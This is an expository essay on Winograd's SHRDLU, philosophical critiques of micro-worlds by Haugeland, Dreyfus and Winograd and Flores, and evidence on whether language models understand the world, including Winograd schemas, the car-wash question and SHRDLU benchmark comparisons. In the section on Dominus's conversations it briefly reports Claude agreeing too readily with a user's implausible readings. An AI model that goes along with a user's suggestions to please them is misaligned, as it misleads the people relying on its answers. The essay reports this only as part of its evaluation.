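The combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as the number of things to combine increases. "A red cube which supports a pyramid" describes two objects. A program that tried every pair among the eight blocks and pyramids on SHRDLU's table would have 8 × 8 = 64 pairs to check. With 10,000 objects it would have 100 million, and if the description involved a third object, there would be a trillion combinations. In general, a description of k objects in a world of N objects gives Nᵏ combinations. Planning has the same problem. If n actions are possible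 at each step, there are nʳ plans of r steps, so ten actions and ten steps give ten billion plans.

SHRDLU narrows its searches with shortcuts, which researchers call heuristics. For example, it rejects blocks of the wrong colour or shape before it looks for a pyramid. Lighthill complained that heuristics contain the programmer's intelligence. He wrote that in chess programs, people supplied the knowledge of what makes a position good, and the computer supplied speed.

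Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied to Lighthill in the same volume. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding good heuristics was one of their aims. In his view, a good heuristic expresses deep knowledge of its subject and has scientific value even if a human supplied it. He thought nobody could yet know whether heuristics could cope with a very large body of knowledge, and he called Lighthill's doubts "almost an act of faith".

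Sutherland was right on that last point. People talk about a world with far more than 10,000 objects in it, so there must be some way to avoid the explosion. The objection therefore counts against SHRDLU's method as a general account of understanding. It counts much less against the claim that SHRDLU understood sentences about its eight objects, because being slow with thousands of objects would not show that it misunderstood those sentences.

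A larger world would also create a problem that faster processing would not solve. SHRDLU could interpret "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" because only one reading fitted what was on the table. In a warehouse full of pyramids on blocks and blocks in boxes, both readings might fit. A person would then consider what the speaker was trying to get done.

### What the speaker is getting at

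At the end of his 1973 chapter, Winograd names two basic shortcomings of SHRDLU. One is the way its parts work together. People can understand "skid, crash, hospital", which has no grammar to help, and "then the other one did the same thing to it", where the words mean little until the grammar is worked out. They rely on whichever source of information is more useful. SHRDLU runs its grammar and semantic routines side by side, but it has no comparable flexibility in which one leads.

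The other shortcoming is that SHRDLU has almost no model of the person it is talking to. Winograd's example is "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" could be the bottle or the table, and general rules about pronouns slightly favour the bottle. But "it" means the table if the speaker has just asked "Where is the tool box?" and the bottle if the question was "Where is the furniture polish?"

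The sentence about the Coke is the same as before, so the hearer must get the answer from somewhere else. They assume that the two sentences are connected, and that the accident explains why the speaker wants the tool box. People use tools to mend tables, not Coke bottles. The reasoning takes longer with the polish. It would be silly to polish a table that has just broken, but a broken bottle spills Coke, which can damage the surface of a table, and that would be a reason to want polish.

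Even this is not quite enough, because the table might have broken and the speaker might have already repaired it and now want polish to hide the marks. Winograd points out that the speaker would then almost surely have mentioned the repair, because otherwise the hearer could not follow. So the hearer has to consider what the speaker wants, what they know about tables and bottles, and what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

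SHRDLU makes a very small start on this by assuming that people don't ask what colour something is if they already know. Winograd wrote that such rules "touch only the tiniest bit" of what a realistic program would need.

It would be hard to add much more to the blocks world, because the user there has no purposes to work out, such as a reason for wanting the pyramid on the block. SHRDLU's answers to a series of "why" questions end at BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO, but with a person, the interesting question is then why they asked.

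### The offer of a squirtgun

Winograd had a good reason for keeping the world small. In the 1973 chapter he considers a sentence about Sam and Bill, who would like to take some girls to the movies, except that "they didn't have any money". We take "they" to be Sam and Bill because we know that the person who invites usually pays. Winograd concluded that a person's knowledge of language is inseparable from their other knowledge. But he thought it would be folly to try to give a program everything a person knows, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program deep knowledge of that, including its equivalent of knowing who pays for a movie.

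The philosopher John Haugeland, who argued that a micro-world eliminates the essential questions, denied that one can cut the world up in this way. In a passage that The Universe of Discourse quotes, he imagines a user who offers to trade SHRDLU a squirtgun for a big red block. The word "trade" is not in the program's vocabulary. SHRDLU accepted a definition of "steeple" earlier, so the user explains that a trade is a free exchange of property. But "free" is missing too, and explaining it brings up "act", which in turn brings up "people". The user then says sorry for thinking SHRDLU was smarter than it is, but "sorry" is not in its vocabulary either.

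The definition of "steeple" stayed within the blocks world, but a definition of "trade" leads out of it.

Haugeland would have preferred a reply in which SHRDLU says, for example, that it already has a water pistol but will give two blocks and a pyramid for the user's slimy old frog. A six-year-old could come up with this, but it takes a lot of knowledge. The first item on Haugeland's list is that a second squirtgun is worth less than the first. One could add that "squirtgun" and "water pistol" mean the same thing, that one can answer an offer with a counteroffer, that the frog belongs to the user, who might trade it, and that calling it slimy and old is a way of getting it for less.

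A programmer could write a procedure for trading. SHRDLU already accepts statements about ownership, such as "the blue pyramid is mine", so the procedure could change two entries in the database and print OK. But without some idea of what things are worth, SHRDLU could not judge which trades to accept, and would give all its blocks for a broken crayon. A thing's worth depends on what you already have, what you want to do with it, how long it will last and whether the other person can be trusted to complete the trade. SHRDLU doesn't connect ownership to any of these considerations, and none of the procedures that Winograd describes for moving a block checks who owns it.

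Haugeland's general claim is that "the world of trading cannot be 'micro'". A programmer can choose a few facts about trading and encode them, but there are "no plausible, non-arbitrary boundaries" on what might matter. The same holds for buying, promising, apologising and most other things people do with words, and the knowledge behind each is connected to the knowledge behind all the others.

This objection is more serious than those about fragility or size, because it would apply even to a perfect SHRDLU. Haugeland wrote that he intended no criticism of Winograd and his colleagues, who had followed up a plausible idea and so made "an important scientific discovery", though not quite the one they expected. They had shown that the world does not divide into independent pieces. The failure of one research programme can't show that nobody will ever succeed, but the blocks world was about as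 favourable a case as anyone could have chosen, and the knowledge that worked there did not connect with anything outside it.

Haugeland's test was also clear enough to run on other systems. Claude answered the same offer sensibly, which is part of the case for language models.

### Facts and know-how

Haugeland's objection leaves open the possibility that a large enough store of facts would be enough for understanding, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it would not. In a lecture on the history of AI, Dreyfus (1998) recalls the optimism that followed SHRDLU, when researchers expected to duplicate human intelligence by building "larger and larger worlds". One of the first signs of trouble he mentions is Eugene Charniak's attempt to get programs to follow children's stories.

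A well-known story from that research shows the difficulty. Two girls are buying presents for Jack's birthday, and one decides to get a kite. The other tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "he will make you take it back". Any child knows that "it" is the new kite. Grammar doesn't settle this, and choosing the kite mentioned last would give the wrong answer, because that is the one Jack already has. A programmer might add the rule that people return a present if they already own one. But the rule fails for marbles, and it fails for kites too if Jack's is torn or he wants a second one to fly with a friend, and each of these exceptions can have exceptions.

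Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they do not start from rules. Much of our knowledge of chairs, for example, is the ability to sit on them, pull them up to a table, and offer one to a guest. We can state facts about chairs if asked, but those facts come from the skill, and no number of them would amount to it. Dreyfus also argued that we recognize what is relevant through skill. A person at a birthday party notices what matters without first considering everything irrelevant.

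On this view, a micro-world differs in kind from a small part of the ordinary world. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted it with the world of business and the world of the theatre. To take part in the world of business, one must already know what people are, what they want, and what it is to owe somebody something. Such worlds are specialised parts of everyday life and depend on the rest of it. SHRDLU's table depends on nothing outside it, which made it possible to program but also means that combining many such tables would not produce everyday life.

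The argument from know-how is harder to assess than Haugeland's, since it is difficult to prove that no set of facts could replace a skill. It applies most directly to programs like SHRDLU, in which a programmer writes the knowledge down. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguish two early visions of AI, which treated computers either as systems for manipulating symbols or as a medium for modelling the brain. A network that learns from examples has no list of facts about chairs, so the argument does not directly apply to it. The brothers still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared people's needs and had something like a human body.

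### Whether a small world is enough

The most direct reply to Haugeland and Dreyfus is that understanding one domain doesn't require knowledge of others. Somebody can understand chess without being able to play poker. SHRDLU knew everything there was to know about its table, so perhaps its understanding was complete but narrow. Readers of *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, defend the program this way. One argues that it had an accurate model of its world, and that if this is not true understanding, they don't know what is. Another writes that it "really did understand its tiny world of logical blocks".

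The comparison with chess is a good one, but it may help the critics more. The rules of chess determine everything a bishop can do, and nothing about real bishops matters to the game. But an ordinary understanding of a toy block includes knowing that a child can trade it, throw it, lose it under the sofa or use it as a pretend telephone. So SHRDLU seems to have something like complete understanding of a game whose pieces are called blocks and pyramids. Whether that counts as understanding the English word "block" depends on how much of the word's ordinary use one thinks a speaker must know.

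Armstrong asks how we know that SHRDLU lacked true understanding. He suggests that we know mainly because the approach later failed in more general situations. If programs of the same kind had gone on to hold ordinary conversations, we would probably now describe SHRDLU as an early example of a machine that understood. Researchers around 1970 did not yet know that the approach would fail. They knew how simple the program was, and they could reasonably take its success as a sign that understanding was simpler than people had thought.

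It would be strange if what a program understood in 1970 depended on what happened to the field afterwards. Later failures can be evidence, just as a student's trouble with the second chapter may show that they had only memorised the first. But Winograd published a detailed account of how SHRDLU works, so we can find out what was in it without looking at its successors. Those failures do refute the hope that more work of the same kind would lead to ordinary conversation.

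Dreyfus was already attacking this kind of AI while optimism about it was still high. Anyone at MIT could also have typed Haugeland's offer into SHRDLU in 1970 and found out at once that the word "trade" was not in its vocabulary.

### Winograd changes his mind

By 1974 Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system on different principles. *SHRDLU resurrection* reprints an answer he gave thirty years later. In it he said that his attempts to extend SHRDLU beyond micro-worlds had shown him its limitations, and that this insight was "the key opening" to his later philosophical views.

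In *What does it mean to understand language*, Winograd (1980) describes how his own view changed. While working on SHRDLU, he had looked for meaning in the procedures that a sentence triggers in the hearer. He had since come to think that this left out what people do to one another by speaking. Asking, promising and warning are actions that create expectations for both speaker and hearer.

Much of this came from Fernando Flores, who had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and came to Stanford after his release from prison. In an interview for Le Monde's *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983), Winograd says that Flores knew from politics how closely language is connected to action, whereas Winograd, as a mathematician and computer scientist, had thought of it more as a formal system. His example is "I will come tomorrow". This does more than describe the future,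 because once I have said it, you can rely on me and blame me if I don't come. Winograd says that a computer cannot act through its words in this way because it is not a member of our society.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was also at Stanford, added sharp comments to a translation of the interview. Next to the passage on promises he wrote that a computer might well be capable of keeping them, then corrected this, with some irony, to "capable of doing what it said it would do". McCarthy apparently thought a machine needed to do no more than that to keep a promise. In Winograd's view, a promise also requires someone who is answerable if it isn't kept. SHRDLU prints OK when it has moved a block, but if the block were in the wrong place, people would hold Winograd responsible, not the program.

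Winograd and Flores set out the new view at length in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). In one of the book's examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another person says yes. The first person looks, can't see any, and asks where it is. The second person answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The answer is literally true, yet the person who asked can fairly complain, since they were presumably thirsty. Defining "water" as a quantity of liquid that one can drink would fix this case, but then someone trying to find out why the shelves are damp would be told no, even with condensation all over the back wall. What counts as water in the refrigerator depends on why someone is asking, and Winograd and Flores did not think that anyone could list the possible reasons in advance.

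This is the same problem as the Coke bottle, but Winograd's conclusion is more radical. In 1973 he had regarded the speaker's purposes as another thing for programs to model. By 1986 he thought that a program can work only with the objects, properties and relations its programmer has picked out, and cannot take account of anything the programmer did not foresee. For example, when the user asks what the box contains, SHRDLU names the blue pyramid and the blue block. It will never say "air", because Winograd decided what would count as contents when he set up the database, so the program never has to judge what is relevant.

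The book takes its account of this background from Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher whose work Dreyfus taught and wrote about. In a passage quoted in the course notes *Creativity And Commitment*, Winograd and Flores report Heidegger's view that we can treat things as objects with properties only because we have first dealt with them in practice. Someone hammering a nail does not ordinarily think about the hammer or its weight until the hammer turns out to be too heavy. SHRDLU, by contrast, starts with a list of objects and their properties.

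The two authors conclude that understanding is "a commitment to carry out a dialog" in which both sides may come to draw new distinctions, not a fixed relation between a representation and the things it represents. By this standard SHRDLU did not understand anything. But the standard is demanding, and it changes the subject to some extent, since a person can understand a note from a stranger they will never meet or answer. McCarthy would also have wanted to know exactly what the program was failing to do. When Winograd told Le Monde that computers lack the brain's "spontaneous, adaptive aptitude", McCarthy commented that anything may look spontaneous to someone who doesn't understand its mechanism.

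The refrigerator example is the stronger part of the case because it gives a test that a system can pass or fail. When a thirsty person asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, a system fails if it answers that there is water in the eggplant instead of working out that the person wants a drink.

In the 2004 answers, Winograd still saw "fundamental gulfs" between how SHRDLU worked and whatever goes on in our brains, and thought the relevant science might take decades or more. His recent remarks on AI are mostly about its effects on people. In *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) lists concerns such as surveillance, the loss of trust in institutions and the replacement of human relationships. In a profile in The Almanac, he calls AI "tremendously useful" for getting things done, but says the difficulty is telling where it really is good from where it only seems good and is "misleading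 from a human point of view".

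## The case that language models understand by modelling the world

Haugeland thought that talk about trading draws on knowledge with no natural boundary. Large language models talk about trading, and about almost everything else, so perhaps they have that knowledge. Mark Dominus, who writes the blog The Universe of Discourse, argued along these lines in February 2026:

1. Speaking coherently requires a model of a large part of the world.
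2. Claude speaks coherently.
3. Therefore Claude probably has something like a model of a substantial part of the world.

Dominus calls the first premise plausible but possibly false, which is why the conclusion is qualified with "probably". In an earlier post on The Universe of Discourse, he writes that Claude has a model of trading, property and water pistols, "or at least of how we talk about such things". This is also a hedge, since a model of how people talk about things might be much less than a model of the things themselves.

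### The box in the pen

The first premise is much older than language models. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) tells a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it in "the pen". Readers can tell immediately that this is a playpen and not a writing pen because they know how big these things usually are.

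Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, suggested in 1949 that a computer could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use their own knowledge. A machine without information about sizes could process the whole story and still be unable to determine which kind of pen was meant. He also compared "the pen was in the inkstand" with "the inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that chooses a meaning for "pen" by checking whether "inkstand" is nearby will get one of them wrong.

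Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why people could not simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Storing facts would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People work these facts out when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same. Masterman (1959) had already discussed the pen example and argued that "reasonably idiomatic" machine translation was feasible despite it.

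Bar-Hillel and Dominus both assume that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but they draw opposite conclusions. Bar-Hillel argued that machines could not have this knowledge and therefore could not translate well. Dominus notes that a machine now handles such sentences and concludes that it has the knowledge. He adds that a universal encyclopedia now exists and that Claude has taken it in. That would explain how Claude has the facts an encyclopedia records, but an encyclopedia is unlikely to mention that toy boxes don't fit inside fountain pens. If Claude knows this, its training must also have given it some way of working out facts that nobody wrote down.

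### Dominus's conversations with Claude

Dominus asked Claude what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen", leaving out the story about John. Claude said it was most likely a playpen or an animal pen, since a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. Both the answer and the reason are right, but they are weak evidence that Claude models the world. As Dominus points out, Bar-Hillel's article and Haugeland's book were presumably in the training data, so Claude could have learned the answer from them.

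He therefore made up another example, "what suit was the king". Claude interpreted this as a question about playing cards. When Dominus changed the question to "what color is the king", Claude answered that the king was more likely to be a chess piece or something similar. When he asked what it would mean if the sentence were translated from German, Claude went back to playing cards, because German card players call a suit *Farbe*, which also means "colour".

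This exchange is better evidence than the one about the pen, because the training data is unlikely to have contained this particular series of questions and each new detail changed the answer in a sensible way. But Claude also agreed too easily. It accepted that "suit" might mean a lawsuit or be a misspelling of "soot", though Dominus thought the grammar ruled out both. It did reject his suggestion that "suit" was a typing error for "age", on the grounds that the letters are far apart on the keyboard, so a habit of agreeing with the user could explain only some of its answers.

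In the blocks-world trial, Claude refused to put a block on a pyramid because the block was much larger and the pyramid had a pointed top. SHRDLU could not give a general reason like this.

However, the conversation was not connected to a simulation, so nothing would have revealed the mistake if Claude had got the sizes the wrong way round. Accounts of SHRDLU are also common on the web, and the training data may well have included a similar refusal.

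Dominus then made Haugeland's offer of a squirtgun for a big red block. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirtgun and Dominus could not reach into the blocks world to hand it one, but it could add a red block if he wanted one. Dominus proposed that they agree on who owned what. Claude accepted, and said it might use the squirtgun to threaten "uncooperative pyramids" into stacking properly.

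To answer like this, a system has to connect trading with handing things over and allow that ownership can change without anything moving. But the conversation hardly tests whether Claude can judge what things are worth, which was also part of Haugeland's point. Claude gave up a block for something it had no use for, which would be a bad bargain if it couldn't create another block at any time. A harder test would give Claude six blocks, ask it to build a tower with them, and have the user keep offering trades.

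These are single conversations, run by someone who says he did it mostly for fun. A language model generates its words partly at random, so another run might have gone better or worse.

### Winograd schemas

Researchers had already tried to turn examples like Bar-Hillel's into a test with right and wrong answers. They started from a sentence that Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. In an earlier version, the demonstrators are women, and Winograd pointed out that someone translating the sentence into French would have to know who "they" were to choose the right gender.

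Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at Toronto, proposed around 2010 that sentences of this kind could replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ only in one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big" or "it's too small", where "it" is the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second.

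The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any program that ignores the word that changes, such as one that always picks the first thing mentioned, will therefore be right about half the time.

The designers also tried to exclude questions that could be answered by word association. They rejected a pair about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. In another pair, they replaced a racing car with a delivery truck because "racecar" and "fast" go together regardless of the rest of the sentence. For the sentence about the councillors, they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could give the answer.

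The only Winograd Schema Challenge competition took place in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six programs. The first round tested pronouns in sentences taken mostly from existing books and articles. In one, a donkey wished that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". The best program scored 58 per cent, after a correction for a punctuation problem in the input, while people scored above 90 per cent. No program reached the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas.

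Language models overtook these programs within a few years. A model can be tested without any special reasoning program by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and comparing the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. If "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" gets a higher probability than the version ending "the suitcase is too big", the model's answer is the trophy. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the scores on the standard set of 273 sentences. The best result rose from 72.5 per cent in May 2019 to 90.1 per cent that November. GPT-3 reached 88.3 per cent the next year without extra training on such sentences. People had scored about 92 per cent on a similar set.

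### Why the test stopped counting as proof

Some of the schemas were easier than they looked because word association was enough to solve them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and somebody has to get "it" repaired or removed. People talk about repairing roofs far more than about repairing trees. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 sentences have this flaw. These sentences cannot explain the whole result. A model that got 90 per cent of all the sentences right, including all 37 of these, would still have got about 89 per cent of the others right.

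The training data may also have contained the answers. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) cites an estimate that up to 30 per cent of the test sentences may appear in the text used to train Llama and other models. Porada and Cheung don't think this undermines their own results, which were similar on collections with almost no overlap.

WinoGrande, a much larger collection of 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers, was meant to fix these problems. A program filtered out sentences that were too easy. Within two years the best models got close to 90 per cent of them right. *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a stricter way of scoring, in which a model earns a point only if it gets both sentences of a pair right. A program that ignores the changed word then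 scores zero instead of 50 per cent. The models of the time did much worse than people on this measure.

Success on schemas also did not carry over reliably to other sentences. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, finds that language models do well on the standard tests but often fail after slight changes that would not trouble a person. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which changing the tense or substituting a synonym caused problems for models.

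Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had predicted something like this in a 2011 email to Davis. He wrote that the challenge would lead very clever engineers to solve one narrow kind of problem without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's three original authors, conclude that he was right. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people seem to use it, and they now call that assumption a mistake.

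This weakens Dominus's first premise, since the sentence about the councillors was one of the clearest examples of language that seemed to require knowledge of the world. But Kocijan and colleagues may have gone too far in inferring from the models' failures on other tasks that the models lacked common sense. The models may instead have learned some of the relevant facts about trophies and suitcases but been unable to use them on every task.

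### Whether patterns in words could be enough

A system can behave perfectly without a model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. They think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

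No table could list every English sentence. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10²⁰ possible twenty-word sentences, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 10¹² words. A language model must therefore produce most of its sentences from general patterns. But those patterns might be about which words go together rather than what can happen.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested these two kinds of pattern against each other by comparing the probabilities that 35 language models gave to pairs of sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". An explorer is unlikely to give out parking tickets, but a brake cannot. On pairs like this, where the impossible word fits the topic and the possible one doesn't, no model did better than chance, and larger models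 often did worse than smaller ones.

This shows that association has a strong effect on prediction, but it doesn't show that the models had no idea what brakes are. They were trained only to predict text, and nobody asked them which event was possible. Association affects people's predictions in a similar way. In an experiment that Michaelov and colleagues describe, readers who had heard about a visit to an art museum and a long wait were more ready for "painting" than for "toothbrush" where neither word made sense, even though they knew that a painting isn't something people wait in.

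There is also no sharp line between patterns in words and knowledge of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough model of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. A network that learned only from word patterns could still learn a lot about the world, because people's descriptions of the world are one of the main causes of those patterns. Mitchell agrees with Dominus that understanding language requires understanding the world, but she thinks a machine exposed only to language cannot gain that understanding, because nobody writes down the most basic facts.

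A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows how language models can miss such a fact. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Model Says Walk*. They gave seven models a similar question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with those for a question about going to a coffee shop.

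If a model applied the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, distance would make no difference. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for coffee, but from a lower starting point. Six switched to driving at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

"Speaking coherently" is ambiguous in Dominus's argument. If it means producing fluent sentences that fit the conversation, a system can do it even when its answer ignores the car, as "Walk, it's only 50 metres" does, and the first premise looks too strong. If it means saying things that fit the facts, the first premise is more convincing, but the second needs evidence from many cases.

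Li, Zhang and colleagues collected such evidence with 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each question, an unstated fact rules out the tempting answer. In the other, a small edit removes that fact, for example by changing a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. A model that always picks the more cautious option gets every question of the first kind right, so they subtracted how often it also does so when there is no need. The difference is 1 for a system that always responds to the fact and 0 for one that ignores it. These are some of the results, from versions of the models available in July 2026:

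| | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The human score is slightly inflated, because the same people's answers decided which questions went into the test. The best models still come close to it, and no fixed habit could produce their scores. Their answers depend on facts that the question doesn't state. The ten models did worst on questions like the one about the car wash, where something has to be brought along. They averaged 73 per cent correct on these and at least 92 per cent on every other kind.

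Results like these support Dominus's conclusion better than his own argument does. They suggest that language models have a good deal of knowledge about everyday situations but use it unevenly. Researchers could learn more by checking whether a model uses the same fact in different tasks. Kocijan and colleagues note that a person who knows that large things don't fit into small containers can use this to interpret the sentence about the trophy, follow a story about packing, load a van or write a program for a robot. A language model that could do only the first would probably have learned something about sentences, but success at all of them, with objects it had never read about together, would be hard to explain without a model of containers. Researchers can also look inside the network for the facts themselves.

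### Broad knowledge and complete knowledge

SHRDLU's knowledge was uneven in a different way. Winograd chose a tiny world so that he could give the program deep knowledge of it, and the program did not lose facts about that world. Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs would have caused it little trouble, because it could count the blocks in its database whenever a question required a count. It also could not make the car wash mistake with a block. Its procedure for putting a block somewhere led to the procedure for grasping it, so the hand never moved to the box without the block it was meant to put there.

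That guarantee covered only eight objects and a box. Claude can discuss German card games, playpens and who owns a squirtgun, while Winograd would have had to write new procedures for SHRDLU to handle each of these. But nothing in a language model's design ensures that it will use what it knows about cars when someone asks how to get to a car wash.

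## How language models do on SHRDLU's own dialogue

Two direct comparisons of SHRDLU with language models appeared in December 2025, and their results look contradictory. In one, GPT-4 tracked the blocks so poorly that it answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly in some conditions. In the other, GPT-5-pro scored 38 out of 41 on Winograd's published conversation.

### GPT-4 and the longer dialogues

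*Probing Spatial Reasoning Ability of LLM with Python-Composed Dialogs by SHRDLU* (Zhao, 2024), which came from an undergraduate project at Smith College, tested GPT-4 on a large set of SHRDLU dialogues composed with Python. The prompts covered containment (which objects were inside which) at several levels of difficulty. GPT-4 did well on the basic tasks but had trouble with complex arrangements after a long series of moves.

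Zhao and Macbeth (2025, *Cognitive Systems Research*) gave GPT-4 dialogues in which a user tells the robot to grasp and move things, then asked it simple questions about where the objects ended up. Accuracy fell as low as 16 per cent in some conditions with longer dialogues.

This is the worst figure, not the average. Suppose a question asks what the red cube is resting on. On a table like SHRDLU's there are nine possible answers: four other blocks, three pyramids, the box and the table. A random guess would be right 11 per cent of the time. If the questions were of this kind, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in the worst conditions.

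Zhao and Macbeth conclude that GPT-4 "appears to be no match for SHRDLU". GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and much stronger ones were available when their paper came out, although they call it state of the art. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, a 2023 technical report, found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, testing it on games in which the player types commands and reads what happens. ChatGPT did about as well as existing systems, but it could not build a model of the game's world by playing, or even by reading the manual.

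### Hesse's forty-one points

Hesse ran the inputs from the version of the conversation on Winograd's website through several systems. Responding correctly to everything would earn 41 points. The GPT models received the state of the table in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the tools for moving the hand, but no pictures. In this table of Hesse's results, the last column is the total time divided by 41.

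| System | Score | Cost | Total time | Time per available point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the original demo | 40 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| GPT-5-pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 h 26 min | 8 min |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 h 14 min | 1 min 48 s |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 min | 35 s |
| Common Lisp port of SHRDLU | 13 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

In the 1973 chapter, Winograd reported that SHRDLU took an average of 10 or 15 seconds a sentence. GPT-5-pro was therefore 30 to 50 times slower than SHRDLU on a computer from around 1970. GPT-5-pro also cost more than two dollars per available point.

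The language models took less of the programmer's time than NLI-GO. Hesse gave them a system prompt and a few tools, and nobody had to write a grammar, whereas van Bergen spent four months on "why?" alone. Once NLI-GO can handle that question, however, answering it costs almost nothing and works the same way every time. Van Bergen expects this kind of programming to provide "a level of determinism that machine learning will never reach".

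### What still runs of SHRDLU

Neither the 40 nor the 13 in Hesse's table is a score for SHRDLU as Winograd ran it. The 40 belongs to TWDEMO, which plays back a script of the conversation and draws the matching movements, so it would print the same replies if every block were in a different place. TWDEMO lost a point even though its replies are Winograd's own. Hesse may not have accepted I DON'T KNOW as an answer to whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, but this is a guess.

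The 13 belongs to a student translation of SHRDLU from Winograd's original Lisp into another dialect of Lisp. For a long time there was nothing better to test. Baker (1994), in *working version of shrdlu*, reported that Winograd knew of no running version. Swenson (2024), in *SHRDLU and MicroPlanner*, announced that the program was running again on an emulated PDP-10.

Swenson describes the repairs in *SHRDLU Source Code?* (Jones, 2024), an online discussion. The 1974 source files came from MIT's tape archive. A few were missing or corrupted, and the programming language had since changed, so some functions no longer existed and others behaved differently. When Swenson typed in the lines from the demo, most of the replies matched exactly. Some lines got I DON'T UNDERSTAND, and one reached a function that only reported that it was not implemented. The program also failed on "to the right of"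 and "to the left of", though its dictionary has entries for both.

It is hard to tell which of these failures were in the original. Much of the code catches internal errors and carries on, so a corrupted file can produce the same I DON'T UNDERSTAND as a sentence outside the grammar. The demo script also predates the rewrite of the early 1970s, whereas the files date from 1974. When Swenson asked about the script, Winograd replied that every command and response in it had gone through SHRDLU, but perhaps in several sessions, with repairs to the program in between.

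Perhaps no single version of SHRDLU ever completed the whole conversation in one session. Hesse also got the restored program running, but the published scores do not include it. Most of the restored program's replies matched the script, so it would probably have done much better than the student translation. GPT-5-nano's tie with that translation is therefore weak evidence of how the model compares with SHRDLU.

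### Three lines from the conversation

The lines of the dialogue differ greatly in what they require. About halfway through, the user asks whether SHRDLU had touched any pyramid before it put the green one on "the little cube". SHRDLU prints YES, THE GREEN ONE.

The "little cube" is the red one. The hand put the green pyramid on it a few lines earlier, when the user asked for the littlest pyramid to go there, and the question is about anything that happened before then. The answer is "yes" because of the earlier request to stack up the red blocks. The green pyramid was standing on the red cube at the time, so the hand had to take it off before it could use the cube. The user had not mentioned the green pyramid in that request, and SHRDLU printed only OK.

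SHRDLU answers from its timed record of events. It finds when the hand put the pyramid on the cube, then searches for earlier movements of any pyramid. NLI-GO keeps a similar record.

The world state that Hesse gave the models describes only how things are now. But a model that moved the pyramid did so by calling tools, and the answer is available in those calls as long as they remain in its context window.

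The typed conversation up to this point doesn't mention that the green pyramid started out on the red cube. A model that has only this text would need a description of the starting arrangement to answer. It would then have to infer that the hand can't lift a cube with a pyramid on top, and so must have moved the pyramid.

Questions about the past remained unusual in blocks-world research long after SHRDLU. *History-Aware Question Answering in a Blocks World Dialogue System* (2020) notes that similar recent systems kept no memory of past events and did not try to reason about earlier states of the table.

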